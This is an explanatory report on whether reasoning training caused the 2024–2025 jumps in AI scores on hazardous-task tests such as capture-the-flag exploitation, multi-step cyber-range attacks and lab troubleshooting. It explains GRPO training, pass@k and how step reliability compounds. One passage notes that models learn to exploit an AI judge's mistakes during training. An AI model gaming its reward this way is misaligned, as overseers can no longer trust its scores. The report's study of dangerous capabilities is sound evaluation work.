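# Reasoning training as the common cause of the 2024–2025 jumps in AI performance on hazardous tasks

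## The claim that one training change caused several jumps

Reasoning training is a way of improving an AI language model after the first and largest part of its training. The model is given problems whose answers a computer can check, writes out its reasoning before answering, and receives a reward when the answer is correct. OpenAI released the first two models of this kind, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI (2024) attributed the models' step-by-step reasoning to large-scale reinforcement learning, which means training by reward. Other developers followed within months, and such systems are now called reasoning models.

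In 2024 and 2025, AI models also improved abruptly on tests of skills that could help someone cause serious harm. A hazardous-task jump is a large rise in the score on such a test from one model generation to the next. Many people in the field believe that reasoning training caused most of these jumps. If so, one advance in training can raise several dangerous abilities at once, and an unexpected jump in one field is a reason to watch for jumps in the others. Otherwise, the jumps in each field have their own causes, and scores in one field are of little use for predicting scores in another.

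### Three families of tests

Exploitation tests measure whether a model can find a weakness in software and use it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has studied more than 30 leading models, grades its cyber tasks by the experience a human would need. Apprentice-level tasks require less than a year. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models completed under 9% of these tasks in late 2023 and just over 10% in early 2024, while the best models of 2025 averaged 50%. In 2025, a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, which usually requires more than ten years of human experience. In April 2026, the technology news site The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed about 85% of the apprentice tasks.

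AISI's trend follows the best model at each date, regardless of who made it. The first and last models therefore differ in size, data, training and age, so the trend shows that performance jumped from 10% to 50% but doesn't show why.

Troubleshooting tests measure how well a model can work out why a laboratory procedure failed and how to fix it. AISI found that the first model to beat human experts on these tests appeared in mid-2024. By late 2025 the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts in relative terms, a little above 80% compared with the experts' 44%. Because the first model to beat the experts came before o1-preview, something other than reasoning training caused that first success, though reasoning training may have widened the lead afterwards.

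The third family tests multi-step attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Each attack takes many dependent steps, so a model must move from one machine to the next and keep track of what it has learned. AISI reported in 2025 that, of the first three stages of a nine-stage range, models increasingly completed the easiest but seldom the other two. By April 2026, AISI had reported a much larger result. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step range that would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

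### From pretraining to a working system

An improvement can enter a model at several stages, and the competing explanations of the jumps point to different ones.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts. The resulting base model has broad knowledge, but developers have not yet shaped its behaviour.

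Developers do that shaping in later training, called post-training. They may show the model good examples to imitate. They may also reward answers that people prefer, which is how earlier chatbots learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Reasoning training is also part of post-training, but it rewards correct results, which a program can often check without a human judge.

Inference is the process of running a finished model each time someone uses it. The model produces its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token takes computing power. Training fixes the model's knowledge, but the user or developer can still decide how much it writes before it answers. Extended inference means allowing many more tokens for a problem, up to a limit called the token budget. Developers often call the computing power used during inference test-time compute. AISI's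 standard budget for single cyber tasks has been 2.5 million tokens per attempt, while its cyber ranges allow up to 100 million.

A scaffold is a program around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and repeated turns. A model alone can write a command, but it needs a scaffold to run the command, see what happened and try again. People usually call the model and scaffold together an agent.

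Reasoning training and extended inference can be used separately, though people tend to speak of them as one thing because they reached the public together. A developer can give an ordinary model a larger token budget, or cut short the reasoning of a model that has learned to reason at length.

### Capture-the-flag tasks and repeated attempts

Most exploitation scores come from capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), in which the solver must exploit a deliberately vulnerable system to recover a hidden string, the flag. Scoring needs no judgement because the string is either right or wrong. The format comes from human hacking contests, so testers can sort tasks by the skill level of the people who usually attempt them. CTFs are also easier than real-world exploitation. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) notes that the contestant knows a weakness exists, receives a hint about the approach and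 follows a linear path to the answer.

A CTF score means little without the number of attempts allowed per task. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 5% chance per attempt has about a 46% chance of solving the task at least once in twelve attempts, because it fails all twelve with probability 0.95^12, or about 54%.

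Small changes in ability can therefore look dramatic. If the success rate per attempt rises from 1% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in twelve attempts rises from about 11% to 46%. But the formula applies to a single task and gives wrong results when applied to an average across tasks. OpenAI, which runs 16 attempts per task and reports pass@12, found that its deep research model with browsing solved about 30% of professional-level CTFs per attempt and 70% within twelve. If every task had the same 30% chance, the model would have solved nearly 99% within twelve attempts. Evidently it succeeds often on some tasks and fails repeatedly on others.

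### Two forms of the claim, and who holds them

The strong form of the claim is that reasoning training and extended inference together explain most of every jump in AI performance on hazardous tasks in 2024 and 2025. The weaker form is that they explain most of some jumps and part of others. One clear counterexample would refute the strong form. The weaker form is much harder to refute, and it has little content until someone names the jumps and estimates how much of each these two factors explain.

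OpenAI came close to the strong form of this claim in February 2025, when it wrote that its o-series, the line of reasoning models that began with o1, had shown "meaningful capability increases because of their ability to reason and leverage test-time compute." OpenAI had hazardous abilities in mind, since the sentence introduces the safeguards it had strengthened, and the same passage mentions deep research's medium risk rating in cybersecurity, in chemical and biological threats, and in two other areas. OpenAI also knows its own training methods better than any outsider. But it offered this explanation without an experiment to separate reasoning from everything else that had changed, and the explanation names two causes, reasoning and test-time compute.

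Both forms of the claim appear in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an October 2025 update to the first edition of that series. The summary attributes recent improvements in mathematics, science and software engineering to reasoning training, "as opposed to developers building larger models". The wording is milder about a page later, where the gains come "in significant part" from new post-training methods and more computing power at inference, and pretraining "still remains important". The update also reports that the four largest training runs to date all belong to models published in 2025, which fits the milder wording better.

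By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had added a doubt in the same series that matters more for hazardous tasks. They observed that most of the evidence on reasoning techniques comes from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagree about how far the benefits extend beyond those fields. This doubt applies most to the troubleshooting tests, because diagnosing a failed cell culture, unlike exploiting software vulnerabilities, is not closely related to programming.

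*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, supports the claim for general ability. Epoch AI fitted competing curves to four measures of progress and found that three had sped up. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fit those three best, with the reasoning line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. Epoch AI found no speed-up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which allows five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It suspects that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted such conditions, but it also had only about a year of earlier data for detecting a change. It warned that the three faster measures emphasize programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer.

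AISI has not committed to one cause. It considers it likely that better reasoning and better scaffolds are "interacting to enhance model performance". Yet AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) measures the faster cyber trend from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. That is a sensible starting point, but choosing it does not test whether reasoning caused the faster trend.

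### The rival explanations

Larger pretraining is the oldest alternative explanation for the jumps. The computing power used in the biggest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and for a decade most progress came from that growth. If it also produced the hazardous-task jumps, a very large model without reasoning training should score nearly as well on those tasks as a reasoning model. Results on general benchmarks are evidence against this explanation. Bengio and colleagues point out that GPT-5 probably took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, yet it scores higher on a range of these benchmarks.

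Better scaffolds could raise scores on every agent test at once, regardless of the model. Testers can easily check this explanation by putting an unchanged model into a new scaffold, and AISI gained nearly 10 percentage points on a set of cyber tasks this way. Web browsing might also help, by supplying missing facts or the answer itself. When OpenAI removed the attempts in which deep research had found hints or solutions online, browsing no longer gave the model a significant advantage on CTFs.

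Image input matters for laboratory work because a novice may have a photograph of a dish but not know how to describe it. In AISI's tests, models overtook experts on picture-based troubleshooting only in mid-2025, about a year after they had done so on text. Developers can also raise scores in one field by adding security material or laboratory manuals to the training data, without changing how the model reasons, and outsiders rarely learn of it. OpenAI listed scientific literature, reasoning data and non-public archives among the pretraining material for o1-preview and o1-mini. Epoch AI attributes o1's gains over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, to reasoning training rather than a large increase in training compute. It may well be right about compute, but that does not rule out a change in the data.

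Image input is of little use in a text-only exploitation task, and laboratory manuals don't help with breaking into a server, so neither could have caused all the jumps. Either could still make the strong form of the claim false, because that form requires reasoning training to be the main cause of the jump in every family of tests.

### What "common cause" requires

Reasoning training is a common cause of the jumps only if the models behind them all had it and each jump would have been smaller without it, with everything else unchanged. To claim that it caused most of a jump, one must also estimate its share. Suppose the best score on a test rises from 10% to 50%, and a model released alongside the new leader, identical except that it lacks reasoning training, scores 20%. Reasoning training then accounts for 30 of the 40 points, or three quarters of the jump.

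In real cases, credit is harder to divide, partly because causes can amplify each other's effects. Suppose an old model scores 10%. A new scaffold alone would raise its score to 15%, reasoning training alone would raise it to 20%, and the two together would raise it to 50%. Reasoning training then adds 10 points with the old scaffold and 35 with the new one, and both figures are equally correct measures of its contribution. If AISI is right that reasoning and scaffolds interact, any percentage attributed to reasoning training depends on the scaffold used to measure it.

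The timing is weak evidence that reasoning training caused progress to speed up, because much else changed when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI lists three changes that came within the same few months: more computing power at inference, heavier use of reinforcement learning, and models that write out their reasoning. Scaffolds and browsing tools were improving as well. The dates also don't line up especially well. Epoch AI places the speed-up on its own general index in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and the speed-up in the task lengths measured by METR, a research non-profit, in October 2024. Estimates of when a trend changed are rough, so the April date does not refute the claim.

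### Three kinds of comparison

Better evidence comes from pairs of models that differ as little as possible except in reasoning. The Epoch Capabilities Index includes some of these pairs. It combines many general benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

| Pair | Without reasoning training | With reasoning training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 and o1 | 137.6 | 142.7 | 5.0 |
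| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, Instruct and Thinking versions of July 2025 | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 |

The 90% confidence intervals do not overlap in any of the three pairs. Epoch AI estimates that the best models without reasoning training gained about 6 points a year on this index, so each gap equals roughly a year of their progress. These scores measure general performance, and reasoning training may improve performance on a given hazardous task by more or less.

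GPT-4.5 came out ten weeks after o1 but had no reasoning training, and it scored lower. Comparing models from the same period keeps the general state of the art roughly constant, though their size, data and design can still differ. The comparison is most informative when those differences should favour the model that scores lower, as they should here because GPT-4.5 was newer. Both models must also take the same test. OpenAI cautioned that its CTF scores for o1 and GPT-4o came from a slightly older set of tasks and might be too low.

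Comparing models built on the same base better isolates the effect of reasoning training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built V3 and R1 on one base model, so larger pretraining cannot explain the gap between them. Other differences in later training still can, including any specialist data used for only one of the two. According to Bengio and colleagues, DeepSeek also used R1's written reasoning to fine-tune V3, so a model counted as having no reasoning training may have gained some of the benefit indirectly. A revised V3 of March 2025 scored 137.1, which closes more than half of the original gap to R1. Where the benefit transfers in this way, the comparison understates the effect of reasoning training. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for most closed models, since developers seldom disclose which of their products share a base.

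An on/off comparison tests one model with its extended reasoning switched on and off. Pretraining, later training and specialist data are identical in both conditions, so if the tester also keeps the scaffold and tools the same, the difference in scores comes from the reasoning the model does at the time of use. That difference may not match the full effect of reasoning training. The model has been through this training even when its reasoning is switched off, and the training may have improved its short answers too, in which case the comparison understates the effect. It overstates the effect if the model answers worse without extended reasoning than a model built to answer directly.

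## How reasoning training works and why multi-step tasks should respond to it

Reasoning training rewards correct answers, mostly to questions in mathematics, programming and science. The reward favours general habits, such as checking a result before building on it. These habits should also help with tasks that don't obviously resemble the training questions, such as breaking into a network or rescuing a failed experiment. When a task has many dependent steps, making each step slightly more reliable can make the whole task succeed far more often.

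### One training step

DeepSeek's training is a well-documented example. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question with one another.

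In each training step, the model answers 32 questions 16 times each. The attempts differ because the model chooses each token partly at random. A program then scores them, comparing the final answer with the known one for mathematics problems and running the code against test cases for programming problems. A second reward, of equal weight, goes to attempts that put the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. DeepSeek did not use another AI model to judge the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit the judge's mistakes during long training runs.

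GRPO turns these scores into advantages. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. Leaving the format reward aside, a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.43, about −0.58. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the two successful attempts more probable and the six failures less so. GRPO caps how much any attempt can gain from one update and adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps and ran 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million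 attempts.

The advantage applies to the whole attempt. Epoch AI notes in a primer on reasoning models that R1's reward depended only on the outcome, not on whether the intermediate steps were right. An attempt that makes an error and corrects it therefore gets the same reward as one that makes no errors. If attempts that include a check succeed more often than attempts that don't, training makes checks more common, even though the reward does not directly depend on checking.

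During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer throughout, although the training did not reward length. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. So even within a single training run, some of the improvement depended on how long the model could reason.

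R1-Zero's output was hard to read and often mixed languages. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with further fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, only slightly higher than R1-Zero, so reinforcement learning alone had produced nearly all of the gain in mathematics.

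### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average of 0, so GRPO sets every advantage to zero and the outcome reward does not change the model. The same happens when all eight succeed.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that G attempts all have the same result, and so give no training signal, is p^G + (1 − p)^G (*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, 2026). With DeepSeek's 16 attempts per problem, this happens in 85% of groups when the model solves the problem 1% of the time, 98% when it solves it 0.1% of the time, and only 3% when it solves it 20% of the time. Problems of medium difficulty are therefore the most useful for training. *DRIFT* (2026) puts the useful range at success rates between 20% and 80%, where at least 83% of groups contain both a success and a failure. The formula gives the same figure for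 groups of eight.

Dividing by the standard deviation helps a little with hard problems, because it makes a rare success count for more. A single success in eight attempts has an advantage of about +2.65, while two successes have an advantage of +1.73 each. But this only helps if at least one attempt succeeds. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems that a model practically never solves. On that paper's set of hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts. Giving the model the opening of a known solution made many of the remaining problems learnable.

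*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this more directly, using 190 mathematics problems that a small Qwen model had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. Training on these problems gave almost no reward signal, so the penalty for drifting from the reference copy dominated the updates. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that performance fell as the model failed every attempt on a larger share of problems, with a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints. The correlation fits the formula, though some of it is unavoidable because a weaker model fails more problems.

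Reasoning training therefore depends on what the model learned in pretraining. DeepSeek attributes its own success to the V3 base model having read a great deal of mathematics and code, which let it produce plausible candidate solutions from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. DeepSeek also observed that some web pages in the pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have passed on some of those models' abilities indirectly. Researchers dispute whether reasoning training adds any ability that the base model lacked, but on either view a better base model leaves fewer problems that the model never solves and so can't learn from. This makes it hard to credit a jump in performance to reasoning training rather than pretraining. For example, rewarding a model for finding a certain kind of software weakness has no effect if its base model would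 never find one.

The problems must also have answers that are easy to check. Epoch AI expects reasoning training to work best where the pretraining data covers the task well and a program can verify the solution. Capture-the-flag tasks meet both conditions, because people publish a great deal about computer security and the tasks are easy to score. Laboratory work does not meet the second, because it can take days to find out whether a change rescued an experiment. Multiple-choice questions about laboratory science, however, are easy to score. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, about 31% in biology and 47% in chemistry. Training thus rewarded R1 for right answers in the subjects that troubleshooting tests draw on, though choosing from a list is easier than diagnosing a failure unaided.

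R1's training had less to do with working as an agent. DeepSeek wrote that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and calculators. DeepSeek had also applied little reinforcement learning to software engineering because testing each attempt took too long. R1 was not much better than V3 on software engineering benchmarks. Any benefit to R1 in a multi-step attack would therefore have to come from habits it learned on self-contained problems. DeepSeek expected to train later versions on tool use directly, which would weaken this objection for newer models.

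### Checking, backtracking and subgoals

As R1-Zero's answers grew longer, the model increasingly checked its earlier work and tried alternative methods. DeepSeek tracked its use of the word "wait" and found that, at one point in training, the word suddenly became much more common in passages where the model reconsidered its work. In DeepSeek's published example, the model stops partway through an equation to re-examine its steps. The released R1 is weaker evidence here, because human annotators and another model had rewritten its first training examples into a conversational, first-person style. DeepSeek warns that the vivid patterns in R1's reasoning mostly reflect the company's own engineering.

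Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested whether such habits matter. They trained two small base models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The models started with similarly low scores and received identical reinforcement learning, with an older algorithm called PPO. After training, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

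To find out why, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, label four behaviours in the written reasoning:

- verification, or checking intermediate results
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into smaller steps
- backward chaining, or working from the target back to the given numbers

Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning, and its performance improved during training as it verified and backtracked more. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters seldom backtracked.

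The researchers then fine-tuned the small Llama on example solutions that displayed these behaviours and repeated the reinforcement learning, after which it matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with the right behaviours but wrong answers worked equally well, while examples that replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length left Llama at 30–35%. Extra tokens were therefore not enough unless the model could use them productively. Llama also caught up with Qwen after further pretraining on mathematical text filtered to contain more of these behaviours.

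This is good evidence that checking and backtracking help a model learn from rewards, but it comes from two small models and one arithmetic puzzle. The evidence on subgoals is less favourable. When Llama started with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two. That may be because Countdown solutions are short and have few steps to divide into subgoals. A long network attack has natural intermediate goals, so the result could well differ there.

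*AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests whether models can spot errors by judging each step in records of an agent's work. On the longest quarter of these records, Google's Gemini became much less accurate with its extended reasoning switched off, but stayed fairly stable with it on. More checking is not always better, since models in the same benchmark also marked correct steps as wrong because they had read imaginary requirements into the rules.

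### How reliability multiplies

Suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and the model has an 80% chance of getting each one right. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing the task is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

Now suppose the model notices three quarters of its errors and retries each of those steps once, again with an 80% chance of success. Retries fix 12% of steps (20% × 75% × 80%), which raises the reliability of each step from 80% to 92%. The chance of finishing all ten steps rises from about 11% to about 43% (0.92^10). A test of single steps would show a gain of 12 points, even though the model now finishes the task about four times as often.

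*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same relation as a task length. If a model completes each step with probability p, it can complete a task of about ln(s) / ln(p) steps with probability s. The last column below gives this length for s = 50%.

| Reliability per step | Finishes 10 steps | Finishes 32 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
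| 80% | 11% | 0.08% | 3 |
| 92% | 43% | 7% | 8 |
| 99% | 90% | 72% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 693 |

Raising the success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a single-step score but lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. This is the main reason to expect multi-step tasks to respond strongly to reasoning training. The size of the measured jump also depends on how long the test's tasks are. Raising the per-step rate from 80% to 92% makes success on a 32-step task almost 90 times as likely, yet the score rises by only 7 points. The score rises most on tasks of about seven steps. A test can therefore show no jump because its tasks are still too long, even though the model has improved as much as it did elsewhere.

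The assumption about retries is fairly close to what agents do. In the example, the model notices 75% of its errors and fixes 80% of those, so it recovers from 60%. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents built on language models recovered from an average of 71.9% of their own errors in successful runs and 37.8% in failed ones. With the same 80% starting reliability, a ten-step task would have a 56% chance of success at the higher recovery rate and a 26% chance at the lower one. The higher rate partly reflects selection, because runs in which the agent recovers are more likely to succeed.

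The assumption that steps fail independently is weaker. A model that succeeds 80% of the time on each of ten steps has an 11% chance of finishing, but so does a model that never fails on nine steps and succeeds 11% of the time on the other. In the second case, taking more care on the nine easy steps doesn't help. Retrying the hard step helps only if the model sometimes gets it right, and a model that lacks the knowledge the step requires will probably repeat the same mistake. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, concludes that independent errors are a useful starting assumption but not an established law. The results it describes look more like two separate outcomes, with some runs going well and others failing completely, and it found no reliable way to predict which would happen.

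### Experiments on long execution

Sinha and colleagues built a task that tests almost purely the ability to carry out steps. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a number attached. At every turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The model needs no outside knowledge and no plan. Most of the models tested got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

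Models became more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. When the researchers filled the earlier conversation with wrong totals, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and it fell further as they inserted more errors. Larger models coped better with long conversations that contained no errors, but they were still subject to self-conditioning. Qwen3 models with extended reasoning avoided it, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

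That result is the closest this experiment comes to showing an advantage specific to reasoning models, and it would help in a network attack, where an agent works for hours with its own failed commands in view. The researchers offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct result instead of continuing the pattern in front of them. Or the effect may arise because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Self-conditioning also declined, without any training, when the researchers trimmed the history that models without extended reasoning could see.

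A second test measured how many numbers a model could add in one turn while getting the sum right at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at four steps, while R1 managed more than 100. The two share a base model, but V3 had neither reasoning training nor the chance to write out its work. Models without reasoning training also managed many more steps when prompted to work step by step, so some of the gap between V3 and R1 comes from writing out the steps rather than from the training itself.

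Models with reasoning training also differed greatly in how many steps they managed, with 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. Given this 18-fold range, whether a model had reasoning training is a poor guide to how long a task it can carry out.

Adding numbers is very different from working in a cyber range, where an agent has to choose among many possible actions. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also read failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they admit it is hard to say objectively which steps were wrong.

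In a later experiment, Pai and Xian (2026, *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*) had OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b calculate a cryptographic checksum through 196 tool calls, each of which depended on the ones before. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to copy four long numbers correctly from one call to the next. If it had been 99% reliable on each call, it would have finished correctly only 14% of the time. With one hosting provider, it produced the right checksum in 21 of the 34 runs that reached an answer, which implies about 99.8% reliability per call. Another 71 runs, including some abandoned development runs, never produced a checksum.

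The model nearly always failed when the software removed its earlier reasoning between turns. It also failed, usually within the first 24 calls, when the software moved the same text into an ordinary message. In the addition task, by contrast, forgetting earlier turns helped, probably because a running total is easier to carry forward than a long calculation with four changing numbers. In both cases, what the software kept in view had a large effect on performance, even though the model's weights stayed the same.

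### Other causes can produce the same jump

A given improvement in per-step reliability helps a multi-step task equally whether it comes from a larger base model or from a model learning to catch its errors. In either case, if the success rate on each step rises from 80% to 92%, the success rate on a ten-step task rises from 11% to 43%. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models from the same family sustained their addition task for more turns, even with extended reasoning off and even when the smaller models already got the first turn right.

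Repeated sampling can do something similar. If a program asks the model for each step three times and takes the majority answer, a step that is right 80% of the time becomes right about 90% of the time, and the ten-step task succeeds in 33% of runs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system split the work into single moves, voted on each one, and made no errors. The model needed no new training.

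Voting works only if the model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. Sinha and colleagues found that it helped little on their addition task, and much less than written reasoning that used the same number of tokens. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a clearer failure in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. Models made almost no errors on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. They tended to repeat the same mistake on those moves, so the majority was wrong too. The researchers instead had the model predict several moves ahead and compared the overlapping predictions. On a 195-move puzzle with 13 pieces on each side, this method raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini to 76%, from 0% when it produced every move in isolation. GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 80% on a 323-move puzzle. Both are reasoning models, and both gains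 came entirely from the procedure used to run them.

A gradual improvement can also cause an abrupt jump in scores. If models become steadily more reliable at each step over several generations, their score on a long task can stay near zero for most of that time and then climb quickly. Sinha and colleagues make this point about METR's measurements, in which the length of task that models can complete grows exponentially. Such growth is compatible with shrinking gains on each step. Larger pretraining could therefore have produced a sudden rise on a cyber range in 2025 without any sudden change in training methods.

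Chen and colleagues call working out how much of a system's performance comes from the model, and how much from the software around it, the most consequential open measurement problem in research on long tasks. They found no controlled comparison that resolves it. The shape of a jump can't resolve it either, because reasoning training, a larger base model and a better scaffold can each raise the success rate on a ten-step task from 11% to 43%.

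## How much comes from the training and how much from longer inference

A reasoning model differs from its predecessor because it has learned habits such as checking and backtracking in training, and because it writes much more before it answers. People who credit a jump to "reasoning" usually mean both, but the two have different consequences for safety. A learned skill comes with the model, so testers can measure it before release and every user gets it at little extra cost. The benefit of longer inference depends on how much a user spends. A model that looked safe on a small token budget may do better on hazardous tasks for someone who pays for ten times as many tokens, even though the model hasn't changed. This already matters on cyber ranges, where testers allow very large token budgets.

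### Reasoning training measured in pretraining compute

Epoch AI estimated the value of reasoning as a "compute-equivalent gain", the multiple of its pretraining compute that an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model. GPT-4o would have needed roughly nine times its pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. By comparison, the reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the models' training compute.

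The calculation starts with a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fits an S-shaped curve f that predicts a model's score from its training compute. Epoch AI then finds the point on the curve where an ordinary model would reach the reasoning model's score, S. It divides that amount of compute by C, the amount that went into the model without reasoning training:

compute-equivalent gain = f⁻¹(S) / C

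The compute-equivalent gain depends on how steeply scores rise with pretraining compute, as well as on the points gained. On a standard logistic curve, each tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(s / (1 − s)), by a fixed amount b, where s is the score. Improving the log-odds by Δ is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(Δ/b). Suppose reasoning raises a score from 50% to 75%, so that Δ is about 1.10. If b is 1.15, the gain is a factor of about 9. If pretraining helps only half as much on that test, b is halved and the same 25 points give a factor of about 81. A compute-equivalent gain can therefore be large because reasoning helps a lot or because pretraining helps little.

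The estimates vary from test to test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 64,000 tokens for reasoning, had a gain four times as high on Mock AIME, a mathematics test, as on GPQA Diamond. On GeoBench, where the model guesses the latitude and longitude where a photograph was taken, reasoning models seem hardly better than others, which implies a gain close to 1. Epoch AI suspects that weak image processing limits the models there and that developers have put less effort into this task than into mathematics. Weak image processing would limit how much longer reasoning can help, but it is not the whole explanation, because reasoning models do notably better on VPCT, another test that uses images.

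Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks for which it had suitable pairs of models, and gains of more than five percentage points on most of the others. Most benchmarks have easily checked answers, so the ninefold figure is a poor guide to laboratory troubleshooting.

### Two ways to divide the gain

For Anthropic's Claude models, Epoch AI also tried to separate the effect of training from that of longer inference. It assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Anthropic's description of 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning as an upgraded 3.5 Sonnet makes this plausible but not certain. Under this assumption, the improvement from 3.5 to 3.7 with extended reasoning off comes from the training, and the further improvement with it on comes from the longer inference. The total gain was around tenfold,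 with a range from 1 to 100. Training and inference contributed about equally, which means a factor of about 3.2 each because the gains multiply.

Epoch AI acknowledges that this split counts some of the benefit of longer inference as a benefit of training, because 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet even with extended reasoning off.

The philosopher Toby Ord corrected for this, using the same data and the same assumption about the base model. He plotted 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, and he extended the line back to 3.5 Sonnet's token count to estimate what 3.7 Sonnet would score at that length. He attributed the difference between this estimate and 3.5 Sonnet's actual score to training, and the rest of the improvement to longer inference.

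| Test | Points from training at equal length | Points from longer inference | Share from longer inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

If Anthropic also improved 3.7 Sonnet in other ways, the points from training include those improvements, and reasoning training contributed even less than Ord estimated. The straight line is more questionable, because no score can exceed 100%, so the line must bend somewhere, and because Ord extended it to answers shorter than 3.7 Sonnet typically gave. Ord replies that an S-shaped curve still leaves training with the smaller share.

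A more basic objection is that the gains may not divide cleanly between training and longer inference. Ord accepts that reinforcement learning taught 3.7 Sonnet to make productive use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. Without that training, the extra tokens might have helped very little, just as meaningless filler did nothing for the small Llama model in the Countdown experiments. If so, most of the 28 points on MATH required both changes. Ord's figures are a good guide to what users pay for, but they don't show how well 3.5 Sonnet would have done with 30 times as many tokens.

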